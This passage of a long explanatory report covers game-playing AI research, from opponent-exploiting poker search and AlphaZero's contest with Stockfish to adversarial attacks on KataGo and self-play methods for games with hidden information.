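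In Coin Toss with the crude blueprint from the earlier example, a safe guesser says heads between 50% and 75% of the time, and Maxmargin picks 62.5%. If the model predicts that 60% of the coins reaching the guesser are heads, OX-Search picks 75%. When the model is right, this earns the guesser $0.10 per coin that reaches them, compared with $0.05 under Maxmargin. But if the holder plays as well as possible, the holder averages $0.50, the same as against the blueprint, compared with $0.375 against Maxmargin. Always guessing heads would earn the guesser $0.20 per coin if the model is right, but could let the holder average as much as $0.75.

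OX-Search therefore uses the improvement that solving makes possible to exploit the opponent instead of to strengthen its defence. Ge and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint, even if its model of the opponent is wrong. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier method that balanced exploitation and defence with an adjustable weight but lacked this guarantee.

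Ge and colleagues tested the methods in Leduc hold'em and a two-round version of hold'em, against opponents who played close to equilibrium with some random changes. OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint at every level of model error. A version of restricted Nash response became more exploitable as the errors grew, although it won more in Leduc when the errors were small. The amounts at stake were modest, at most around 20 mbb/game in head-to-head play, partly because the opponents made few mistakes.

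OX-Search uses the model only to estimate which hands the opponent has brought into the subgame. It assumes perfect play from there on, so it cannot plan for later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) addresses a similar gap in programs that search only a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of the rest of the game. The estimate normally assumes both sides play well from that point.

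The smallest test is a version of Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so a player who hides the ship there is certain to win. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, an earlier method averaged 0.25 when it looked only one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, the same as it would score if both sides played perfectly. It had to look three moves ahead to find the winning corner, while the new method found it by looking one move ahead.

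Where the search stops, the new method allows for two possibilities. If the opponent is following the model, the method simulates the rest of the game using the model's strategy, including its mistakes. If not, the opponent may choose from a short list of prepared strategies. As in a restricted Nash response, *p* sets the weight on the first possibility.

In Leduc hold'em, Milec and colleagues set *p* to 1 and tested their method against four crude opponents. Against one that only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second, average winnings rose from 1 to 2.3. Against a variant that could also be pushed into folding in the second round, they rose from 1 to 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, they rose only from 2.475 to 2.536, because few of these opponents had such glaring weaknesses late in the hand. Because of the short list, the method also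 could not recover an unexploitable strategy in Leduc, even when set to ignore the model. In all these tests the program was given the opponent's strategy in advance, whereas a poker player has to work it out from the hands.

### Testing the worst case before playing

Li and Huang's program starts with no information about its opponent. It sorts situations in Leduc hold'em into 12 groups, counts the opponent's actions in each, and compares their frequencies with those of equilibrium play. It treats a difference as a mistake only when the whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest mistake consistent with the interval. It then computes restricted responses for increasing values of *p*. Before playing any of these responses, the program calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each one, and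 discards those that exceed a limit of 0.15 chips a hand.

The researchers tested this against 24 scripted opponents for 800 hands at a time. Half the opponents made one or two blatant errors, such as folding the best possible hand, and the other half deviated slightly everywhere. Gains are in chips per hand above equilibrium, averaged over the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
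|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response only after test bets have shown a profit | 0.034 | 11 | not calculated |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

Alternating between equilibrium and a best response earned about as much as a restricted response but was far more exploitable. A best response makes extreme choices when the model gives two actions nearly equal value, and an opponent can punish those choices even if the program makes them only half the time. A restricted response avoids them because the solver computes it against an opponent who would exploit them.

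The budget added little profit, since fixing *p* at 0.5 gave over 90% of the same gain and happened to stay within the limit. In another test with *p* at 0.7, however, exploitability reached 0.248. The budget matters most against an opponent who is setting a trap. When one opponent first played badly and then switched to the best response, the program lost 0.009 chips a hand, while a version without a budget lost 1.25.

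Even the best of these methods earned less than a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have earned. Most of the shortfall came from a lack of evidence. Li and Huang estimate that about 1,000 observations are needed to confirm a shift from 10% to 28% in how often an opponent takes an action, while 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each group of situations. In a longer test against the 12 opponents who deviated slightly everywhere, the program found something to exploit in one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

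Libratus played 30,000 hands against each professional, but those hands were spread over vastly more situations than Leduc has, and the professionals kept changing their play. The exact worst-case check, which takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, is also impossible in the full game. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information "quite limited" so far.

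Gathering evidence can be risky if the program has to make unusual bets to see how the opponent reacts. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) restricts the program, even when it is probing, to strategies whose worst case stays within a fixed distance of its blueprint's. Other recent work uses a neural network both to interpret the evidence and to choose the response. *AlphaExploitem* reads the previous hands of a session with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This avoids having to group situations by hand, but unlike Li and Huang's program, it does not calculate its worst case before each hand.

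### How professionals use solvers

Professional players now do a version of this away from the table with commercial solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. Pitt (2026), in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*, describes one for pot-limit Omaha, a form of poker with four private cards each. Its nodelocking feature lets the user fix how an opponent plays at one decision, and the solver works out the best reply. For example, if the user makes an opponent reraise too rarely, the solver has the other player open with many more hands.

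The user can enter an overall frequency instead of specifying what the opponent does with every hand. The solver then finds the least exploitable way for the opponent to play at that frequency. This is a cautious assumption, since a real player who reraises too rarely probably also reraises with the wrong hands. The program also has eight ready-made opponents whose tendencies apply to every decision in the hand, including a "maniac", a "calling station" who rarely folds, and a "glass cannon" who attacks aggressively but defends timidly.

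Nodelocking resembles a restricted Nash response with *p* set to 1 at the locked decision and 0 everywhere else. The opponent may adjust any other part of their play but never corrects the locked mistake. In the one-bet game, if the caller were locked at 30%, the bettor's best response would be to bluff with every worthless hand. The calculation doesn't allow for a caller who catches on, so the player has to judge how reliable the assumption is and how long it will last. Pitt describes the features but gives no evidence of how much they increase winnings.

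### Predicting human mistakes in chess

Even in chess, which has no hidden cards, a player can choose moves that a particular opponent is likely to answer badly. In Milec and colleagues' example from noughts and crosses, opening in a corner instead of the centre still guarantees a draw and gives a weak opponent a chance to go wrong, so it carries no risk. A move that loses against correct play but wins against an expected blunder is a gamble. If a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the gamble is better than a certain draw only when the blunder is more than 50% likely.

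The best-known models of human chess mistakes are the Maia networks, which McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They trained nine networks, each on online games by players of a different skill level, to predict the move a person would make instead of the best one. The networks matched the human move about half the time, more often than strong chess engines did, and each was most accurate for players near the skill level it had trained on.

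*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022) found that retraining a network on one person's games made it a few percentage points more accurate at predicting that person's moves. This required thousands of games from each player, but Maia4All, a 2025 successor, needs only about 20.

These studies measured how well the models predicted moves, not whether a program could use the predictions to win more games. A strong engine would gain little from them against most people, since it already wins almost every game from an even start. A model of human error could help more when the engine begins without its queen, or when ordinary best play would lead to a draw. Even then, a model that is wrong about half of all moves is a weak basis for playing risky moves, though it could still help an engine choose between moves that are equally good against perfect play.

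## What did AlphaZero remove from chess programs, and what did it keep?

AlphaZero removed the hand-written rules that chess programs had used to judge positions and decide which moves to examine, and used a neural network trained by self-play instead. It kept the rules of chess, a hand-designed description of the board and a hand-written search procedure. Stockfish, the engine it beat, later adopted a learned evaluation too but kept its own type of search, and that combination now leads computer chess.

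### A chess engine in 2016

Silver and colleagues describe the parts of Stockfish, an open-source engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Like other traditional engines, Stockfish scored a position *s* with a weighted sum of hand-made features, written φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*, where φ(*s*) lists the features and *w* their weights. The features included material, mobility, king safety, pawn structure and the squares the pieces stood on. Developers tuned the weights both manually and automatically.

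A sum like this is reliable only when the position is not about to change sharply. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, the material count shows a gain of one pawn, although the other side can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore used a quiescence search, which played out unresolved captures and checks before applying the evaluation.

The main search was a form of minimax called alpha-beta, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level. It then looks at a second move, and the first reply it examines wins the opponent a knight. The engine can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because it already knows the move is worse than the first.

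Other shortcuts were less certain, and many relied on knowledge of chess. Null-move pruning assumes that a side always has a move better than passing, so if it would still be winning after giving up its turn, the engine can stop examining that line. This fails in the rare positions where every legal move makes things worse, so Stockfish used simple rules to recognize them. Futility pruning skips a move if even the largest likely gain would leave the score too low. Stockfish also searched checks more deeply and unpromising moves less deeply.

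Alpha-beta search saves the most work when it examines the best moves first, so Stockfish had rules for sorting them, such as putting captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones near the front. It also stored positions it had already searched, and it had a book of opening moves and tables of perfect play for endings with six or sometimes seven pieces.

Before AlphaZero, researchers had tried replacing the hand-made evaluation with a trained one. Silver and colleagues list several such programs, including Giraffe and DeepChess. Giraffe's network learned by self-play and reached the level of an international master, while DeepChess learned from human games and played at the level of a strong grandmaster. All of these programs kept alpha-beta search, and none could compete with programs that used the best hand-made evaluations, which were much faster to compute.

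### One network and a different search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, *v*, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

Before each move, AlphaZero uses these outputs to look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a series of simulations from the current position. At every step, the search favours moves that have a high probability from the network, a high average value in earlier simulations and few visits so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there. Promising moves therefore collect most of the visits, and in a match AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

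The main difference from alpha-beta is that AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations of many positions. Silver and colleagues argue that a network's evaluations contain occasional large errors, which tend to cancel out when averaged. Alpha-beta's minimax search looks for extreme values, so it can carry the largest error back to the current position. This explanation seemed to fit the failure of earlier programs that combined networks with alpha-beta, though Stockfish's later success with that combination counts against it.

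Training starts with a network of random numbers, so the first games are close to random. AlphaZero plays both sides, running 800 simulations per move. It records the share of visits that each move received, **π**, and the final result of the game, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the following quantity, called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

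The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term measures how poorly the network predicted the search's choices. If the search visited one move 560 times and another 240 times, **π** is 0.7 and 0.3. If the network had given each move a probability of 0.5, the term would be 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched **π**. The third term discourages very large numbers inside the network, and the constant *c* sets how much it matters.

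The second term lets the program improve without a teacher. The search has looked ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to guess those choices, the next search starts from a better guess and can improve on it again.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in about nine hours. It played them on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, and a single chip would have needed about five years.

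### What people still designed

Silver, Hubert and colleagues write in *AlphaZero* (2018), a post on DeepMind's website, that the program's algorithms "know nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". The preprint lists more that people supplied. The search uses perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The program also ends very long games as draws, and it scales the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

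The description of the board is hand-designed too. It consists of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of them mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven previous positions, and others record castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. The network's output covers 4,672 possible moves, arranged by starting square and type of move, and the program removes the illegal ones. Neither the input nor the output format specifies that a queen is worth more than a knight. When the researchers replaced this arrangement of moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower, but the result was almost the same.

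The search procedure is the largest hand-written part of AlphaZero. Its settings had been tuned automatically for Go in an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, and Silver and colleagues reused them for chess and shogi. Training changes the network but never the search, so although AlphaZero learned from scratch, it was not an end-to-end system.

Libratus also combined self-play with a hand-written search, but it needed a simplified version of poker, whereas AlphaZero could consider every legal move. AlphaZero's search depends on both players seeing the whole position, so it would need major changes to work for poker.

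### Two matches against Stockfish

The preprint reported a 100-game match. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), reported a longer match under different conditions. In the scores below, a draw counts as half a point.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
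| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

The conditions of the first match may have held Stockfish back. A fixed minute per move made its time management useless, since it could not use less time on easy moves and more on hard ones. It had only 1 gigabyte of memory for positions it had already searched, although it examined about 4 billion positions in a minute. It was also not the newest version, and it may have suffered from playing without a strong opening book. The two programs ran on such different hardware that nobody could say whether the contest was equal.

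The second match dealt with most of this. Stockfish had the same number of processor cores as in the TCEC championship and could vary how long it spent on each move. The researchers ran further matches against the newest development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship, and AlphaZero won all of them.

Hardware is harder to equalize, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero is designed for them. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, which is roughly like running AlphaZero on a machine a tenth as fast. A hardware advantage would have to be very large to explain that result.

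The objections had some merit, though. On chess's Elo rating scale, a score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and 57% to about 50. Luck would not easily explain a drop that large. Fairer conditions for Stockfish are one possible reason, but longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws, which would lower the better program's score.

### What happened to hand-made evaluation

Stockfish's developers kept improving the hand-made version for another two years. When they announced Stockfish 11, they put it 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. This gain was larger than AlphaZero's lead in either match, although gains measured mostly against older versions of the same engine often shrink against other opponents.

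DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so the main test of its method against newer engines came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design. By 2020 this approach and Stockfish's were nearly level. According to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, only 26 of the 200 games in that year's final had a winner. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won a rematch 53.5 to 46.5, after Leela won the previous season's title.

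In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), to evaluate positions. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough on an ordinary processor for alpha-beta search, which has to evaluate millions of positions a second.

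In a test of 60,000 games reported on the Stockfish website, the new evaluation scored 63% against the hand-made one, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The developers had trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, each taken from a search of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without running one. Unlike AlphaZero, the network learned from answers supplied by an existing engine. If that engine used hand-made evaluation, the first networks also inherited some of the knowledge built into it.

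For three years Stockfish contained both a hand-made and a learned evaluation. Its developers removed the hand-made one in 2023, and the change was released in February 2024 with Stockfish 16.1. Stockfish no longer directly uses any of the features in the 2016 formula to evaluate a position.

People still design the network's inputs, however. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that describe threats between pieces. According to its release notes, Stockfish 19, released later that year, removed redundant threat inputs and added new ones for pairs of pawns. Together with changes to the training, these made the engine up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18. The developers also used a strong Leela network to score the hundreds of billions of positions in the training data, so Stockfish now learns partly from a descendant of AlphaZero.

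| Part | Stockfish in 2016 | AlphaZero | Stockfish in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hand-made features | Piece positions and facts the rules require | Piece positions, threats and pairs of pawns |
| Evaluation | Weighted sum | Network trained on self-play results | Network trained on positions scored by a Leela network |
| Choosing moves to examine | Mostly hand-written rules | The network's probabilities and the search's averages | Mostly hand-written rules |
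| Search | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta |

### Stockfish and Leela in 2026

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since Season 18, in 2020, and Leela was often the runner-up. Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in the finals of Seasons 23 to 28 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). Stockfish won 36 games and lost 21 in the Season 28 final, in September 2025 (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). Leela lost one of those games by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug.

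Leela did not reach the Season 29 final in spring 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that a newer engine, Reckless, took its place. Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41 in April, winning what Chessdom counts as its nineteenth title and its twelfth in a row. Leela is still close to the top. A contributor to the same forum discussion as Blass noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the division that decides the finalists, though Blass considered those games too few to be meaningful.

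Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes Leela's developers as saying that their best transformer network is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than the best of their older convolutional networks when both play without search. Leela has still fallen behind Stockfish, which uses a much smaller network inside a much faster search. The comparison depends on the organizers' choice of machines, because Leela needs graphics processors and Stockfish runs on ordinary processors.

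In chess, learned evaluation has clearly beaten hand-made evaluation. Learned guidance for the search has not beaten hand-written rules in the same way, and alpha-beta works very well with a network that is fast enough. Silver and colleagues were right to question the belief that alpha-beta is inherently superior, but alpha-beta's later success shows that it can work despite a network's errors. Stockfish's developers have replaced its best-known hand-crafted part, the evaluation, with a network they now train with Leela's help, so Stockfish's lead is not a victory for hand-crafting over learning.

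### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

A more serious objection to learned play comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat it.

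The adversary, a program trained to beat KataGo, learns much as AlphaZero did, but it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary can query the network without limit but has no access to its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule stopped this by forbidding KataGo from passing while a pass could still matter. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and the rule barely changed KataGo's strength in ordinary play.

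When the researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, it found a deeper weakness. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human amateur would notice the threat in time, and amateurs easily beat the adversary.

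Looking further ahead helps KataGo surprisingly little. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move. This second adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already well beyond human strength. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72%, though over only 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

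One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. People have also used the attack to beat several other Go programs.

### Attempts to repair it

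From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. First, they tested later KataGo networks that had much more of this training. Second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to stop it. Third, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can more easily connect distant parts of the board.

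| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same network, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

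All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The exception, which won 91% in the first row, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the 65% adversary won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, and the 81% adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits. KataGo could also learn to beat almost any particular adversary, but each time the researchers could train another that won, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo.

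In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the ring adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that an adversary trained against the new network would succeed more often. KataGo's developers released their first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. They report that these networks are stronger and more efficient, but they have not reported results against these attacks.

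KataGo's 2–1 loss to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, attracted more attention that summer. People using the ring attack had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to do so. Shin had a two-stone head start, and Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that in the deciding game he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. His win was impressive because KataGo usually beats professionals at this handicap, but he played solid, ordinary Go and did not rely on a hidden flaw.

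### Strong play and exploitability

The attacks on KataGo are a clear case of opponent exploitation. Like the best responses that Johanson and colleagues computed in limit hold'em, the adversaries do extremely well against one program and badly against others. Their win rates also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which its games against people and other programs had not revealed.

AlphaZero probably had the same kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65% of its Go games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits. Nobody has shown that the best chess engines have a flaw this severe, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

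Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since the transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets strategies it wouldn't choose. For example, if it never tries to capture a ring of stones, it doesn't learn to defend one. Both teams suggest that CFR, the method behind Libratus, might be more robust. But CFR's guarantee applies only to the game it solves, and Lisý and Bowling found that leading poker programs were very exploitable because they had solved simplified versions of poker.

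AlphaZero, like Libratus, does not model its opponent. Its search uses the same network for both sides, so it predicts that the opponent will choose moves much as it would. This works well against strong, conventional players. Against an opponent who targets its weaknesses, the program predicts wrongly and does not correct the error in the next game, however often it has lost in the same way.

Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an opponent is still learning to attack it. Libratus's overnight repairs worked in a similar way. But only four people were looking for weaknesses in Libratus, while KataGo's developers face programs that can search for them over millions of games.

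## Can a program learn games with hidden information from self-play alone?

AlphaZero's method does not work in games with hidden information, because its search depends on every position having a single value. Researchers first got around this with networks that evaluate a position together with the players' beliefs about the hidden cards. More recently, simpler self-play methods have beaten the best human at Stratego. In 2026 one of them roughly matched a strong older program at full no-limit hold'em, though the best poker programs still search during play.

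### Why one value per position is not enough

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show the problem. If either player throws scissors, the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2, instead of 1 each. One player chooses first and keeps the choice hidden until the other has chosen. In equilibrium, both players throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

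Against an opponent who plays this mix, rock loses 1 point 40% of the time and wins 2 points 20% of the time, for an average of zero. Paper and scissors also average zero. A program that looked one move ahead, as a chess program does, would find three positions of equal value and couldn't work out the 40%, 40% and 20% mix from them. It could choose rock every time, which is fine against an opponent who never changes strategy but loses badly to one who notices.

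| First player's strategy | Opponent's best reply | First player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | −1 |
| Always scissors | Rock | −2 |
| Rock and paper, half the time each | Paper | −0.5 |
| Each throw a third of the time | Rock | −0.33 |
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | Any | 0 |

Unlike a chess position, the position after the first player throws rock has no fixed value. If the opponent is sure of the rock, they throw paper and win 1, but if they wrongly expect paper, they throw scissors and lose 2. The hidden rock is therefore worth −1 or 2 to the first player, depending only on what the opponent believes.

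The solution is to assign a value to the opponent's belief about the throw instead of to the throw itself. If the opponent correctly believes that the first player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the first player's average score is the smallest of three numbers: *p* − 2*s* if the opponent replies with rock, 2*s* − *r* with paper, and 2*r* − 2*p* with scissors. The smallest is never above zero, and it equals zero only when *r* and *p* are both twice *s*. A one-move search using this formula would find the equilibrium.

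Poker has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a player who holds the second-best possible hand against an opponent with the third-best. A player who knows this can bet heavily and win a lot, but one who thinks the opponent has the best hand may fold the same cards and lose money.

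### Networks that value beliefs

DeepStack, published in March 2017, put this idea into practice. Like Libratus, it uses CFR during play, but it stops after a few actions instead of solving to the end of the hand, and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. It can therefore solve from the first bet and needs no blueprint.

DeepStack's network takes as input the size of the pot, the shared cards, and each player's range, meaning the probability of each private hand they could hold. DeepStack sorts the 1,326 possible hands into 1,000 groups, and the network estimates what each group is worth to each player. CFR changes both ranges on every pass, so the program has to run the network again each time, whereas a chess program evaluates a position once.

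After each action, DeepStack discards the strategy it computed and keeps only its own range and a list of what the opponent could earn with each hand. This list is much like the fixed payoffs in Libratus's augmented subgames. Moravčík and colleagues explain that the program never has to assume that the opponent has played a particular strategy, and that it never rounds an opponent's bet.

Stopping the search after four actions reduces the game from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, and including only a few bet sizes reduces it to about 10^7. A single graphics card could solve that in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's errors are below *ε* and CFR runs for *T* passes, exploitability is less than *k*₁*ε* + *k*₂/√*T*, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the game. Running four times as many passes would halve the second term, but reducing the first requires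 a better network. But the proof assumes the search includes every bet, so it does not cover the version that played people.

To train DeepStack's network for situations with four shared cards, the researchers generated 10 million of them at random, including the players' ranges, and solved each one with CFR. They then solved a million situations with three shared cards, using the first network to estimate what came next. Moravčík and colleagues call this learning from self-play. CFR does play against itself, but people designed the generator that produced the training situations, and the solver allowed only two bet sizes. People also had to choose a method for grouping hands, though only to simplify the network's input.

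In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional poker players by a statistically significant margin. Its opponents were weaker than Libratus's. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* calls them "non-elite", and Zarick and colleagues say that many of them strayed far from the play that professionals and poker programs consider sound. Brown, who built Libratus, co-wrote both papers and so was commenting on a competitor, but the second paper's criticism is based on hand records that DeepStack's developers released.

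### A reimplementation and a stronger version

Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack and had it play 150,000 hands against Slumbot, which won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Slumbot looks up every action in a strategy computed in advance and does no search. They then built a stronger version, Supremus, with the same type of network. The margins in the last row are one standard error.

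| | DeepStack | Supremus |
|---|---|---|
| Training situations with three shared cards | 1 million | 5 million |
| With four shared cards | 10 million | 20 million |
| With five shared cards | None | 50 million |
| Bet sizes considered for the next action, besides all-in | 3 | 6 |
| Result against Slumbot (mbb/game) | −63 ± 40 (reimplementation) | 176 ± 44 |

The reimplementation's loss is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it may have been about as good as Slumbot. It was also not an exact copy, because Moravčík and colleagues had not published every detail. But the gap of 239 mbb/game between the two versions is four standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance.

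Supremus also used a faster-converging variant of CFR and ran entirely on a graphics processor, which made each pass more than six times faster. None of these changes added rules about how to play poker, except perhaps the longer list of bets. The original idea was sound, but DeepStack had too little data and computation to take full advantage of it.

*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops, which avoids networks that take beliefs as input. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the choices would be rock, paper and scissors, and the first player would have to find a mix that does well against all three. In poker, even a few strategies give the opponent many options, because the opponent chooses separately in each situation. Ten strategies in each of 100 situations allow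 10^100 combinations.

The program made some of these strategies by altering its blueprint, for instance by multiplying the chance of folding by ten. This gave strong results with little computation. But the blueprint still came from CFR in a simplified game, and people chose how to alter it.

### ReBeL and the cost of listing every hand

ReBeL, which Brown and others introduced in 2020, came closer to AlphaZero. It treats the players' shared beliefs as the position. It is as if both players announced how often they would take each action with each possible hand, and a referee who can see the cards then acted for them. The cards stay hidden, but the announcements are public, so everyone can follow this version of the game.

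ReBeL plays this game against itself. It searches from the current beliefs, trains its value network on the result and moves on to new beliefs, so its training situations come from its own play rather than a random generator. Its win over Dong Kim, one of Libratus's four opponents, is good evidence that it was better than Kim, but the match was only 7,500 hands against one person.

The method requires a probability for every possible set of hidden information. This is manageable with 1,326 poker hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, so no program could list them all. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) reached expert level at Stratego with self-play and no search, but the best human players remained stronger.

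### Self-play with a brake

DeepNash uses a policy-gradient method. A network gives a probability for each action, and after each batch of self-play games, training raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the others. Researchers long distrusted this approach for games like poker because self-play can cycle between strategies, as it did between always bluffing and never bluffing in the one-bet game. They instead used neural versions of CFR and of fictitious play, in which a program repeatedly learns the best response to the average of its earlier strategies.

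A policy-gradient method can also stop the circling if it limits how far the strategy moves. Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, shows how. At each step, it chooses the new strategy π that maximizes

E[*q*(*A*)] − *α* KL(π, ρ) − (1/*η*) KL(π, π_old)

The first term is the average value of the actions. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term penalizes differing from a reference strategy ρ, usually one that makes all actions equally likely. The third term penalizes changing the strategy too much in one step. The constants *α* and *η* set the strength of these penalties.

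The second penalty pulls the result away from the true equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, if both players use this penalty with equal probabilities as the reference, their strategies settle at the following points.

| Penalty weight *α* | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent could win per throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 30.6% | 26.7% | 0.23 |
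| 0.1 | 41.3% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 0.02 |
| Approaching zero | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |

A program can begin with a strong penalty, which keeps the early learning stable, and weaken it as the strategy improves.

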